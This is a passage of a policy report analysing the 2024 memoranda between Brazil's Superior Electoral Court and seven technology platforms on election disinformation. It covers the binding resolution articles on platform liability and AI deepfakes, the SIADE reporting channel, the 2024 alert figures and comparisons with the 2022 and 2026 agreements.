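# The 2024 agreements between Brazil's Superior Electoral Court and technology platforms on election disinformation

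## What are the 2024 agreements, who signed them, and do they bind anyone?

In the first week of August 2024, two months before Brazil's municipal elections, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE, from Tribunal Superior Eleitoral) signed a memorandum of understanding with each of seven technology companies: Telegram, Kwai, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Google and X. Each memorandum lists what the company would do with the court against disinformation about the election. The promises are voluntary, and no memorandum sets a penalty for breaking them. Three expressly free the company from liability if it does not deliver. The duties that could cost a platform money came from the court's own rules on election propaganda, which it had tightened that February.

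A specialised branch of Brazil's judiciary runs the country's elections. The TSE, which has seven judges, organises the vote, writes the detailed rules for it and judges election cases. The 27 regional electoral courts (TREs) below it handle most disputes in municipal elections, such as those of October 2024, when voters in more than 5,000 municipalities chose mayors and councillors. A platform that signs an agreement with the TSE is therefore dealing with both a regulator and a judge.

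The court began working with platforms in 2019, in a programme for the 2020 elections. It made the effort permanent in August 2021 because it had concluded that disinformation campaigns do not stop between elections, according to *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais* (Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026). The Permanent Programme deals mainly with falsehoods about the electoral courts, the electronic voting machines and the electoral process. It had 165 partners by the end of 2024, according to the court's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024* (2024). Platforms join the programme, then sign a memorandum for a particular election.

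On 12 March 2024 the court added a coordinating body, the Integrated Centre for Confronting Disinformation and Defending Democracy (CIEDDE). Its job during the election period was to connect the TSE and the regional courts in real time with federal prosecutors, the Federal Police, the justice ministry, the government's legal office, the telecommunications regulator, the bar association and the platforms. All seven memoranda mention the centre.

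### The seven signatories, and Microsoft

Telegram and the short-video app Kwai signed their agreements on 1 August, and the TSE's president, Justice Cármen Lúcia, countersigned both the next day (the TSE's memorandum with Telegram (2024), no. 7; the TSE's memorandum with Kwai (2024), no. 28). Meta and TikTok signed on 2 August, as did the court (the TSE's memorandum with Meta (2024), no. 29; the TSE's memorandum with TikTok (2024), no. 34). Meta's agreement covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp. LinkedIn's agreement was signed on 4 August (the TSE's memorandum with LinkedIn (2024), no. 35). Google signed on 5 August and the court on 6 August (the TSE's memorandum with Google (2024), no. 33). X was the last platform to sign, on 6 August, and the court signed early the next morning (the TSE's memorandum with X (2024), no. 32). A judicial order took X offline in Brazil later that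 month.

Six of the signatories are Brazilian subsidiaries. Telegram Messenger Inc., registered in the British Virgin Islands, signed for itself through a Brazilian lawyer. American companies run Meta's services, so in its agreement Meta's Brazilian subsidiary often promises only to help, or to intercede with those companies.

The agreements share a structure of three groups of actions, with some variations. The first group spreads reliable information through a TSE notice in Facebook and Instagram feeds, an election page on TikTok, and a selection of civic apps in Google's app store. The second trains court staff and, in most of the agreements, judges in how the platform works and what its rules are. The third aims to contain disinformation, mainly through cooperation with CIEDDE and a channel for the court to pass on citizens' reports of false content. Meta's agreement also has a clause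 on advertising, and LinkedIn's has one on transparency reports. Telegram's puts everything in a single list.

Microsoft has no memorandum of its own. The TSE's results report lists the seven companies above as its platform partners for 2024, and the only one connected to Microsoft is LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. LinkedIn's Brazilian company signed for LinkedIn alone, so its memorandum doesn't cover any other Microsoft product.

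The confusion probably comes from a pact on online disinformation that a different court, the Supreme Federal Court (STF), signed in early June 2024. The STF is Brazil's constitutional court, and it signed with companies "such as YouTube, Google, Microsoft, Kwai, TikTok, and Meta", as MercoPress reported in *Brazil* (2024). It is part of the STF's own programme, which dates from 2021 and concerns attacks on that court's reputation. The chief justice at the time, Luís Roberto Barroso, called the pact an administrative partnership focused on media education, with no bearing on any case before the court. MercoPress did not name X, but its list gives only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that X did not sign.

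### What the clauses on legal force amount to

None of the seven memoranda requires either side to pay the other. Their other clauses differ more than one would expect from documents signed within a week of each other.

| Memorandum | No. | Expires at the end of | Right to leave | Liability for not delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSE–Telegram | 7 | 2025 | Either side, at any time, by written notice | Expressly excluded, along with sanctions and fines |
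| TSE–Kwai | 28 | 2025 | Either side, at any time, by written notice | No clause |
| TSE–Meta | 29 | 2024 | Either side, no conditions stated | Expressly excluded, along with sanctions |
| TSE–X | 32 | 2024 | X only, if official changes substantially affect the cooperation | Expressly excluded, along with sanctions, where X is unable to comply |
| TSE–Google | 33 | 2024 | Either side, at any time, by written notice | No clause |
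| TSE–TikTok | 34 | 2024 | Either side, at any time, by written notice; a second clause repeats the right | No clause |
| TSE–LinkedIn | 35 | 2024 | No clause | No clause |

Six of the seven agreements also contain a promise of "reasonable efforts", which lowers the standard from achieving a result to trying to achieve it. LinkedIn's has no such promise, and no exit or exemption, so on paper it is the firmest. This probably reflects drafting more than a heavier burden, since LinkedIn made only modest commitments to provide curated election news, training material and a transparency report in Portuguese.

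The wording of the commitments also varies. Most of the companies "undertake" to act, while Telegram "declares the intention" to do so. Google "may" cooperate with CIEDDE, but the other companies will, though X will do so only within its technical and commercial capacity.

The missing exemption may in theory leave Kwai, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn more exposed than Meta, Telegram and X, but it is hard to see what the court could claim in practice. The four texts set no fine and provide no procedure for a breach, and the parties are to settle anything unforeseen by common agreement. Under three of the four, the company could also withdraw by letter. The longer terms for Kwai and Telegram change little, because 2025 had no scheduled elections and both texts lapsed before the general elections of 2026.

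X's exit clause is unusual because it covers changes made by the TSE "or by other government bodies" and gives the court no matching right. The wording suggests that X expected trouble from the Brazilian state and wanted to be able to leave the agreement.

### The rules that do bind

The electoral rules are another matter. The TSE regulates election propaganda through Resolution 23.610 of 2019, and the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) inserted several articles on platforms into it. Two carry most of the weight. (The wording below is that of the 2024 campaign; the court amended the resolution again for 2026, as Artigo 19 (2026) notes.)

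Article 9-D applies to any internet service that allows political or electoral content. Such a service must adopt and publish measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of "notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts" that could harm the integrity of the election. The article lists six:

- terms of use and content policies that fit this aim;
- effective reporting channels, open to users and to institutions;
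- corrective and preventive action, including changes to recommendation systems;
- openness about the results of that action;
- in election years, an assessment of the service's impact on the integrity of the election;
- better technical and operational capacity.

A platform may not sell paid promotion for such falsehoods. If it detects one, or a user reports one, it must immediately stop promoting and monetising it, block access to it, and then investigate the accounts involved. Under the article, these duties arise from the platform's own duty of care and apply without any notice from a court. The court may also order a platform that carried a paid falsehood to carry a correction free of charge, with the same reach.

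Article 9-E attaches liability. During the election period a platform is jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if it does not immediately make certain content and accounts unavailable. Joint liability means that an injured party can pursue the platform for the whole of the damage, and not only the person who posted. The article covers five cases:

1. anti-democratic acts that fall under listed articles of the Penal Code;
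2. notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts that affect the integrity of the election, including voting and counting;
3. serious and immediate threats of violence against electoral judges, prosecutors and staff, or against court buildings;
4. hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi or fascist ideology;
5. fabricated or manipulated content, AI-made content included, that lacks the labels the resolution demands.

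The memoranda leave the platforms' other legal obligations unchanged. The exemptions in the Meta, Telegram and X texts cover only the promises in those texts. If Meta had ignored a report of a fake voting date, it would have owed the court nothing under memorandum no. 29, but it could still have faced a claim under article 9-E.

The memoranda add activities that the rules do not require and give more detail on some that they do require. Articles 9-D and 9-E do not mention training judges or showing the TSE's messages to users. Article 9-D calls for "effective" reporting channels without fixing a form or a deadline; the memoranda name a channel and contact people, and three of them set a 24-hour target. Meta's memorandum also adds detail on advertising. The resolution already banned paid promotion in the days around a vote, and the memorandum gave the dates (4 to 7 October and 25 to 28 October)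 and specified which accounts Meta would block from buying advertisements.

Pontalti and colleagues go further and suggest that the memoranda can serve as evidence that a platform complies with the duty to have suitable policies. That seems generous, because a company that promises to judge reports by its own policies shows only that it has policies, not that they are good enough for article 9-D.

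### Too weak, or too much pressure?

The memoranda and the resolution have drawn criticism from opposite directions.

In *Brazil's Electoral Court brings platforms closer ahead of presidential elections*, Global Voices complained that the memoranda for the 2022 elections would achieve little because they were non-binding, so a platform that failed to carry out the listed actions would face no consequences. The criticism applies at least as well to the 2024 agreements, since three companies had terms written into theirs saying that there would be no consequences.

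By 2024 the court no longer relied on the memoranda alone. Enforcement had moved into articles 9-D and 9-E, and the voluntary memoranda now covered mostly logistics, for which goodwill may be enough.

The second reply is that companies did act on unenforceable promises in 2022. Meta took action on 85% of the 530 items the court flagged to it, and TikTok removed 106 of 128, according to figures Pontalti and colleagues take from the TSE's report on that election. This is evidence against the view that such promises are empty, but their table has no comparable figures for Twitter, Google or WhatsApp, and a platform that did badly had no reason to volunteer its numbers. Pontalti and colleagues credit the memoranda with teaching the court how platforms work, through years of regular contact, but call them still "incipient" as a form of co-regulation and hard to evaluate from public data.

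Instituto Sivis, a think tank in Curitiba, made the opposite complaint about the resolution in *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo* (2024), published two months before the memoranda. Sivis argued that Article 9-E makes platforms liable for leaving the wrong posts up but not for taking lawful posts down. Because the categories are vague and content moderators rather than judges apply them, a cautious company would remove whatever looks risky. In Sivis's view, the state would then have outsourced censorship without ordering it. Sivis expected the harm to fall hardest on the roughly 3,000 municipalities without a local news outlet, where people depend on social media for local politics and can rarely afford a lawyer. It also objected that the court had legislated on a question still before Congress.

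Sivis wanted judges to apply article 9-E only to unmistakable falsehoods, such as claims the press had already refuted, and never to opinion. It argued that Congress should repeal the article after the elections.

The Supreme Court has largely answered the objection to the TSE's authority. Justice Edson Fachin took the preliminary view that the TSE had not exceeded its powers with an earlier resolution, from October 2022 (STF, 2023), and the full court upheld that resolution in December 2023. Those decisions do not address the worry that platforms will remove too much, though. Under the 2022 resolution, the TSE ordered a platform to take down a specific web address and fined it by the hour for refusing, whereas article 9-E requires the platform to guess what to remove before it receives an order.

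Article 9-G of the resolution requires the TSE to publish its removal decisions in an open repository, including those that refused removal. To guess how the court would rule on a new post, a moderator can compare it with posts the court has already judged. This helps with recycled rumours about voting machines, which are probably a good share of the problem, but much less with a new allegation about a small-town mayor.

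Article 9-E also looks less unusual now than it did in 2024. Itabira Online reported that on 17 June 2026 the Supreme Court (STF) unanimously settled a general rule on platform liability, confirming a position it had taken a year earlier. The rule makes platforms liable for failing to remove certain serious content immediately, and its list of such content begins with almost the same offences against democracy as article 9-E. The STF's list, however, is closed and consists of serious crimes. The second case in article 9-E, "notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts", is not tied to criminal law in this way, so Sivis's criticism that it is vague still has force.

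It is difficult to judge how much the threat of liability influenced the companies' decision to sign. Cármen Lúcia was the reporting judge for the February resolution and also signed the August memoranda, so the companies must have seen the connection. But Facebook, Google, TikTok, Twitter and WhatsApp had signed similar memoranda in 2020, four years before article 9-E existed, which makes it less likely that pressure was the main reason.

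Sivis predicted over-removal before the campaign began and gave no count of lawful posts removed. The closest it came to reporting an observed effect was on advertising. Another new article, 27-A, required platforms that sell political advertising to keep a detailed public archive of it, and defined political content so broadly that, according to Sivis, the largest platforms stopped selling such advertising. Google did stop, but Meta did not. Meta's memorandum set dates for suspending candidates' advertisements, which would have been pointless if candidates could not buy any.

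## What did the companies promise about AI content, and how did the reporting channel work?

None of the seven memoranda contains a specific commitment on AI-generated content or deepfakes. The drafters can hardly have overlooked the subject, since the court had banned deepfakes from election propaganda five months earlier. Meta's memorandum cites the same February resolution when it discusses advertising archives. Both sides probably saw little point in a voluntary promise on something the binding rules already covered.

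### The binding rules on AI

Article 9-B of the electoral rules, which the TSE added in that resolution, requires labels on election propaganda that uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the propaganda must state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and name the technology used. Audio must carry this notice at the start. Still images need a watermark and a mention in the audio description, videos need the notices required for both audio and still images, and printed material needs a notice on every page or side.

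The article exempts adjustments to picture or sound quality, graphic elements such as logos, and customary campaign montages, such as a candidate and a supporter placed in one photograph. Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars if they disclose them, but not to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks the labelling or chatbot rules, the platform must remove the content or suspend the service immediately, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

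Article 9-C contains two bans. The first covers fabricated or manipulated content that spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts capable of harming the fairness or integrity of the election. The second covers deepfakes, whether they help or hurt a candidate, and defines them as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. It applies even when the person depicted consents, so candidates may not deepfake themselves. A faked photograph falls outside the second ban, but it still needs a label, and the first ban applies if it spreads a falsehood.

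A breach of either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. It also calls for an investigation under the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime to produce or sell videos with untrue content about candidates or parties. A judge can impose a fine as well.

After the 2024 campaign, there was still disagreement about how literally to read the deepfake ban. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a note from three Brazilian civil-society groups, described two readings. Under the literal reading, any synthetic alteration of a person's image or voice is illegal, even if nobody could mistake it for real. Under the other, the content is illegal only if it is hyper-realistic and looks authentic.

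Two months later the court adopted the literal reading in a case from the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza. The campaign material used AI-manipulated speech to make Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise, Cristiano Ronaldo and others appear to declare support for the candidate Evandro Leitão. On 8 May 2026 the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal against a fine. It held that the ban is objective, so nobody has to prove that the material could mislead a voter. The ruling came nineteen months after the vote, which suggests that courts are slow to clarify a rule that platforms have to apply at once.

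On 2 March 2026, the court voted unanimously to tighten the rules for that year's general elections (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bans new synthetic content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or statements from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content is labelled. It also requires platforms that sell political advertising to give advertisers a field for declaring AI use, and lets a judge shift the burden of proof to the accused when manipulation is too hard for the complainant to prove.

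Boselli and colleagues doubted that the 72-hour ban adds much, because the court's unchanged deepfake ban already covers most of the same material all year. They also warned that campaigns could use the shifted burden of proof to challenge genuine footage, whose creators may have no technical record proving it is real.

### Indirect links between the memoranda and AI

Kwai and Telegram came closest to a commitment on AI. Both agreed to receive and analyse reports of conduct that may breach the electoral rules as amended in February 2024 (the TSE's memorandum with Kwai, the TSE's memorandum with Telegram). Those rules include articles 9-B and 9-C, so the reports can cover unlabelled AI videos and deepfakes.

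TikTok's reporting channel covers AI content indirectly. Under its memorandum with the TSE, TikTok accepts reports of content that may break "applicable legislation", judged against the repository of decisions. According to the TSE's results report, one of the repository's categories is AI content that breaks the labelling rules or spreads disinformation. LinkedIn's memorandum also refers to the repository but covers a narrower class of reports.

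Meta labeled AI images during the campaign, although its memorandum doesn't mention the practice. The TSE's results report has only one sentence on the matter, which refers to Meta's "special attention" to it. Meta (2024) gave the details in a post-election report, published in December to meet its transparency duties under the electoral rules. Meta labels photorealistic images made with its own AI tool, and images that users post from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. In certain cases, advertisers on social issues, elections or politics must declare realistic images, video or sound that they created or altered digitally.

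Between 1 August and 31 October 2024, more than 26,000 political and social-issue advertisements from Brazil carried the label "digitally created", about 1.5% of the more than 1.7 million that Meta accepted in those months. The figure relies on advertisers' own declarations, so it excludes any digitally created advertisements they did not declare. Meta gave no count of labelled images in ordinary posts. The automatic labels it described apply to images, whereas the court's deepfake ban covers audio and video, so the overlap between them is limited.

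### From a citizen's alert to a platform's decision

The reporting channel ran through SIADE, the court's online alert system. The TSE rebuilt it for 2024 and gave the regional courts, the public bodies in CIEDDE and the platforms their own logins. An alert could pass through six steps:

1. A citizen fills in a short form with the web address of the content, and can attach files.
2. The TSE's disinformation unit shelves alerts that lack the minimum information or fall outside the programme. To the others it adds context, such as a fact-check or an official clarification.
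3. The unit forwards the alert to a regional court if the matter is local, to a public body if it needs investigating, or to the platform.
4. The platform's staff open the report in SIADE. For Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X, the court also promised an email about each new report.
5. The platform decides what to do, then records its action and its reasons in the system.
6. The unit checks that the platform has done what it recorded. It flags serious cases in a daily report to the court's president, because they may call for more than an administrative response.

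Moderators need the exact web address because they cannot act on a vague description such as "a video about the mayor". Five of the memoranda require the court to supply the address. Kwai's and Telegram's do not, although people filling in the SIADE form are asked for it anyway.

All seven memoranda keep the SIADE reporting channel separate from court orders. A SIADE report is a request for review, and the platform may review the content and take no action. Under the TSE's memorandum with Meta, receiving a report creates no duty for the company to act beyond its own policies. In the TSE's memorandum with X, the company added that its reports are informative and that any measure it takes should not automatically be read as confirming an electoral offence.

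By contrast, platforms must comply with an electoral judge's order. The judge may give them less than 24 hours to do so if a post repeats a falsehood about the voting system or the electoral process that the TSE has already ordered removed.

### What each company agreed to review

The reporting clauses differ in what the court may report, what the company measures the report against, and how fast it must work.

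| Company | Ground for a report | Standard of review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Potential illegality" in content; on WhatsApp, also accounts suspected of mass messaging | The law and Meta's own policies, with no duty to go beyond those policies | 24 hours |
| TikTok | Content that may break applicable law, judged by the repository | TikTok's policies | "Best efforts" within 24 hours; TikTok must signal if it needs longer |
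| X | Possible breaches of X's own rules | X's rules only | Receipt and processing within 24 hours |
| Google | Specific content sent through the channel; no ground stated | Google's policies | None |
| LinkedIn | Disinformation about the electoral process, judged by the repository | LinkedIn's policies | None |
| Kwai | Possible breaches of the electoral rules | Not stated | None |
| Telegram | Possible breaches of the electoral rules | Not stated | None |

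None of the three companies promised to remove anything within 24 hours. TikTok promised to try to finish reviewing a report in that time, and X promised to receive and process it. Meta's wording is ambiguous, since the 24 hours could apply to the court's forwarding of the report as well as to the company's review, though they more naturally apply to the review.

The platforms that accept a wider range of reports make looser commitments about handling them. Kwai and Telegram accept the widest range, including any report about AI, but their agreements set neither a deadline nor a standard for deciding them. X has a deadline but accepts only reports of violations of its own rules, so the court could not report a deepfake that those rules allow, even if it was illegal in Brazil. Google's clause is the vaguest. Google agrees to review any specific content reported to it, based on its policies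 (the TSE's memorandum with Google).

Meta's memorandum lets the court report content posted in WhatsApp Channels, which are public broadcasts, and the phone numbers of accounts suspected of mass messaging. The court cannot report content in private chats or groups. If a fake recording of a candidate's voice spread through family groups, the court could report a number that seemed to be sending it in bulk, but not the recording itself.

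The comparison table in the report by Pontalti and colleagues makes the clauses look more uniform than they are. It lists a clause on screening by the TSE for X, and the use of the repository as a standard for both X and Meta. X's agreement has neither provision, and Meta's provides for screening but doesn't mention the repository.

### A hypothetical deepfake on Kwai and LinkedIn

In a hypothetical case, someone posts an AI-generated video on Kwai and LinkedIn ten days before the vote. In it, a candidate for mayor seems to admit taking a bribe. A voter reports both copies through SIADE, giving the web address of each.

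The report can properly go through Kwai's channel, because Kwai agreed to analyse possible breaches of the electoral rules. The video probably breaches article 9-C, since it is synthetic, alters a living person's image and voice, and harms a candidate. Kwai's representative receives the report and analyses it, but the memorandum sets no deadline and no test, so what happens next is open.

If the same video appeared on LinkedIn, the court might not forward the report. The court is to forward content that may be disinformation about the electoral process, which the TSE's memorandum with LinkedIn describes as disinformation concerning the electoral courts, the voting system and the election in its different phases. A false confession by a candidate does not clearly fit that description, but a sympathetic official might still forward the report on the grounds that the campaign is a phase of the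 election. LinkedIn would then apply its own policies, again with no deadline. The report would have fitted both memoranda if the fake candidate had announced that the vote was postponed.

The binding rules would apply to LinkedIn either way. The candidate could also skip the channel and ask an electoral judge for a removal order, which would probably be wiser with ten days left.

Other platforms' agreements raise the same difficulty. All seven memoranda state their purpose as confronting disinformation "against the electoral process". SIADE covered more, because for 2024 the TSE extended it from four categories of complaint to every form of disinformation listed in the electoral rules. A citizen could therefore properly report an attack on a candidate through SIADE even though some platforms had never agreed to handle such reports there.

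### The 2024 figures

SIADE received 5,250 alerts between 4 June and 27 October 2024, the day of the run-off, according to the TSE's results report. The count includes alerts from the two months before the companies signed the memoranda.

The disinformation unit shelved 1,972 alerts, well over a third, because they lacked basic information or were out of scope. It sent 1,287 to the regional courts. São Paulo's court received 432, while those of Amapá, Tocantins and Roraima received fewer than ten each. The unit sent 2,127 to the platforms, most of them about WhatsApp. These figures add up to 5,386, more than the total number of alerts, so some alerts must be counted in more than one group, and the figures cannot be treated as shares of the total.

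The public bodies in CIEDDE acted on at least 70 alerts, mostly by opening procedures such as police inquiries. The unit itself analysed 255 alerts directly related to national issues, including attacks on the electoral system. That number is small given that the memoranda mainly address this kind of falsehood, but perhaps unsurprising in municipal elections. The court did not publish a count of alerts about AI content.

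The court also did not publish what the platforms did with the 2,127 alerts. Pontalti and colleagues criticised the lack of figures on reports per platform, response rates, measures taken and overall outcomes. Without these figures, outsiders cannot compare the companies or judge how well the channel worked. The criticism is fair, especially since the court had designed the new SIADE so that each platform would log its action and its reasons, and had published outcomes for Meta and TikTok after the 2022 election.

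Meta's December report fills part of the gap. Between 1 August and 31 October, Meta reported, the TSE referred more than 1,000 separate active WhatsApp accounts to the company, with these results:

- WhatsApp had already banned more than 70 before the referral.
- It banned more than 20 because of the referral.
- It reviewed more than 900 and found no breach of its policies.

Only about one referral in fifty led to a new ban. Meta says most of the referred accounts showed no sign of automated or bulk messaging and may just have sent somebody an unwanted message. That is plausible, since a voter who receives political spam cannot tell how many others received it. But WhatsApp was applying its own definition of abuse, and no outsider has the data to check its decisions. Over the same three months, it banned about 4.8 million Brazilian accounts for bulk messaging or spam, vastly more than it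 banned because of the court's referrals.

Less information is available for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta took action against fewer than 100 items and accounts for breaking its policies or electoral law, and sent fewer than ten more to fact-checkers. Those figures combine the court's reports with complaints that users and organisations made through a separate Meta channel. Meta did not say how many reports it received, so the share it acted on cannot be calculated. Electoral judges issued more than 3,000 decisions ordering restrictions on content on the same three services, so most of the pressure to remove content there came from court orders and very little from SIADE.

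## How did the 2024 agreements differ from those of 2022, and what did 2026 keep?

The 2024 agreements covered slightly fewer services than those of 2022 and included fewer public-information projects, but they brought the companies into one reporting system. In July 2026 the court signed new memoranda with the same seven companies. At least two of the new texts mention AI, and at least two no longer provide for the shared system for the court's reports.

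### Thirteen services and seven companies

Before the 2022 general election the TSE formed partnerships with 13 platforms, which Pontalti and colleagues list as Amazon, Facebook, Google, Instagram, Kwai, LinkedIn, Spotify, Telegram, TikTok, Twitch, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. The court counted services in 2022 and companies in 2024, so the drop from 13 partners to seven does not mean that the programme shrank by almost half. Three of the 13 services belong to Meta and two to Google.

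The 2024 agreements covered 11 services from seven companies, down from 13 services from nine companies in 2022. Amazon, Spotify and Twitch (which Amazon owns) dropped out, and Meta's newer network Threads joined. The three services that left still had to follow the electoral rules if they carried political content, but no 2024 memorandum gave the court a contact person or reporting channel at any of them.

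### What changed, company by company

The description below of what Google, TikTok and Meta promised in 2022 is based on the summary by Pontalti and colleagues. Telegram's promises are taken from the TSE's memorandum with Telegram (2022).

| Company | Only in 2022 | In both years | Only in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Election Doodle; online course for voters; Trusted Flagger training; report on political ads; verification of political advertisers | Civic apps in the app store; search-trends page; training; page explaining Google's policies | Project Shield; reports through CIEDDE's channel |
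| TikTok | Feedback on reports; enforcement statistics; support for fact-checkers; removal of fake accounts | Information page; election label; help with the TSE's live broadcasts; training | Reports through SIADE, with a 24-hour target |
| Meta | Election label on posts; Instagram chatbot; stickers; guide for women in politics; workshops on hate speech | Notice in users' feeds; WhatsApp chatbot; access to advertising data; training | Suspension of candidates' ads around both voting days; reports through SIADE |
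| Telegram | Marking of false posts; notice to users about the TSE's channel | Verified TSE channel; tools for a TSE chatbot | Training; reports through CIEDDE's channel |

Google dropped the most commitments, but two of them concerned political advertising. In 2022 it agreed to publish a transparency report on political ads in Brazil and to verify everyone who bought them. Google stopped selling these ads in Brazil after the court's February 2024 resolution, so it had little to report and no buyers to verify. The missing clauses therefore don't show that Google had become less careful about advertising. But its 2024 memorandum with the TSE has no advertising clause at all, so Google could have resumed selling political ads without breaching it.

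The ban does not explain why the 2024 agreement also lacks the Doodle and the online course. The Doodle would have shown an election-themed logo to everyone who opened Google's search page. The course taught voters about election disinformation and how Google's platforms work. In 2022 Google also set out the subjects of eight training sessions, including YouTube, Google Ads and the system for sending court orders. The 2024 text names two subjects for training court staff and judges: Google's measures against disinformation and its policies.

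In 2020 the TSE joined Trusted Flagger, a Google programme that gives selected organisations better tools for reporting content, and feedback on what happens to their reports. The 2024 reporting channel may have been meant to replace it, although Google did not promise feedback in the memorandum. Project Shield, the one new service, defends websites against attacks meant to knock them offline, which is useful to an electoral court on voting day but does not address false content.

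The promises missing from TikTok's 2024 memorandum with the TSE matter more for accountability. In 2022 the company agreed to tell the court what became of the court's reports and to provide statistics on how it enforced its policies. The new SIADE partly replaced the first promise, since platforms were to record there what action they took and why. The memorandum doesn't replace the second, though article 9-D separately requires platforms to be open about the results of their work. Fact-checkers lost the specific support TikTok had offered them but could still attend its training.

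The court's grounds for reporting TikTok videos also changed. In 2020 it could report content that might harm the integrity of the election, and in 2022 content that might break TikTok's own rules. The 2024 text refers to content that may break Brazilian law. TikTok still decided what to do under its own policies, so the court could report more content but gained no control over TikTok's response.

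The main addition for Meta was the advertising suspension. It applied to the accounts that candidates, parties and coalitions had declared to the electoral courts, so Meta would have needed another way to catch ads from undeclared pages. According to the TSE's 2024 memorandum with Meta, the company had also complied with the new rules by adding information on whom ads targeted and how many people they reached to the Ad Library, its public archive of advertisements.

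The 2024 agreement kept the WhatsApp chatbot and gave more detail about who would pay for it. Meta waived its fees for civic messaging through approved providers, up to 10 million conversations a month, until 31 January 2025. The agreement dropped the written commitment to put an election label on Facebook and Instagram posts, although Meta had labelled 74 million Facebook posts in 2022.

The court's 2024 memorandum with Telegram dropped one remedy and widened the range of content the court could report. In 2022, Telegram said it could mark posts or channels that contained inaccurate information, even if they broke none of its rules. The court acknowledged that the marking tool was still under development, so it may never have had much effect. The 2022 agreement also limited reports to serious disinformation about the electoral process, required the court to identify everyone who complained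 and limit the number of complaints per person, and let either side suspend the reporting channel if the other misused it. The 2024 memorandum dropped these conditions and let the court report any possible breach of the electoral rules.

Pontalti and colleagues left Kwai and LinkedIn out of their 2022 comparison. In its 2024 memorandum with the TSE, Kwai promised an election page that users could find by searching for election terms, at least one live broadcast with official information, and a plain-language version of its election policies. LinkedIn's 2024 memorandum provides for election news chosen by LinkedIn's editors. LinkedIn also promised to remove fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behaviour under its policies, much as TikTok had in 2022. Its training for court staff covered how to write posts that suit LinkedIn, which has little to do with disinformation.

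### One route for reports, but no duty to remove

All the 2022 memoranda that Pontalti and colleagues analysed let the court send reports to the company. WhatsApp accepted reports of accounts suspected of mass messaging, Facebook and Instagram accepted reports of possible disinformation about the electoral process, and Telegram agreed to open a channel for reports within 15 days of signing.

The court had created its reporting system, SIADE, in 2022 out of a 2020 channel for complaints about mass messaging. In 2024 the companies agreed for the first time to receive reports inside that system, with CIEDDE as the common point of contact. This gave the court one place to record what it had sent and what each platform had done. It was probably the most useful change in the 2024 texts, although the court did not publish the outcomes.

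The companies also opened more of their training to judges. In 2022 they had focused on the staff of the TSE and the regional courts. Including judges made sense for a municipal election because judges across the country had to rule on local disputes and send orders to platforms they might never have dealt with.

In both years, the companies kept the final decision on whether to remove content. Pontalti and colleagues point out that no company agreed in 2022 to remove everything the court reported. None agreed to do so in 2024 either. In its plan for the 2022 election, the court called its approach "structured self-regulation", meaning that platforms would apply their own policies and the court would press them to do so quickly and consistently.

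### How the platforms responded in 2022

The 2022 results are better documented than those for 2024 in one respect, because two companies disclosed what they did with reports from the court. Meta acted on 85% of 530 items, and TikTok removed 106 of 128 links (83%). The two rates are not quite comparable, since Meta counted any measure it took, not only removals.

These rates are high for companies with no duty to act, probably partly because the court sent items it already considered suspect. Between 21 June 2022 and 23 March 2023, SIADE received 43,559 alerts, and the court forwarded 26,285 of them to platforms. The 658 items in the Meta and TikTok figures make up at most 2.5% of those forwarded alerts. Pontalti and colleagues found no breakdown of what the platforms did with SIADE alerts.

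They give the forwarded share as 68% and say that the court shelved the other 32%. But 26,285 forwarded alerts out of 43,559 is 60%. The percentages may be based on a smaller total, of about 38,700 alerts, or one of the figures may be wrong. The counts are safer to use than the percentages.

The platforms' wider removal figures are much larger but harder to interpret, because each company uses its own rules and categories, and a post removed for hate speech may have nothing to do with an election. During the campaign, Meta removed 310,000 items for violence and incitement and more than 290,000 for hate speech. TikTok removed 66,000 videos, and YouTube removed 10,000 videos and 2,500 channels.

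The companies also reported on different periods. For the aftermath of the election, including the attack on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, Meta counted removals from 16 August to 8 January, while TikTok counted those from 8 to 15 January. Pontalti and colleagues recommend a standard format with a minimum set of data. This seems right, since the 2024 rules require platforms to be open about results but do not specify how to present them.

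During the same election, NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, examined Facebook ads at the request of the newspaper *O Globo*. It found that Meta had approved at least 21 ads containing election disinformation between 26 June and 31 July 2022, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil investigations show that big tech companies are breaking electoral court memorandum*. Researchers from a national institute on digital democracy and the Federal University of Bahia also found flaws in how Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube checked content.

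NetLab's figure is a minimum, so it cannot show how often Meta's review failed. Meta rejected 135,000 political ads in connection with the 2022 election, but that number cannot show this either, because it does not separate false ads from those rejected for other reasons. The period NetLab studied also ended two weeks before the official campaign began, and the volume of political advertising may have been quite different during the campaign.

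The Resource Centre treats these findings as breaches of the memorandum, which seems too strong for the 21 ads. Meta had promised to give the court access to advertising data and to receive reports from the court, but the summary by Pontalti and colleagues lists no promise to keep every false ad off Facebook. The ads are better evidence of a gap in the memorandum's coverage. By 2024, the electoral rules had filled that gap by forbidding platforms to sell promotion for such falsehoods.

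### Why the alert counts do not show progress

SIADE received 5,250 alerts in 2024, about an eighth of the 2022 figure. This drop does not prove that disinformation fell by that much or that the new agreements worked.

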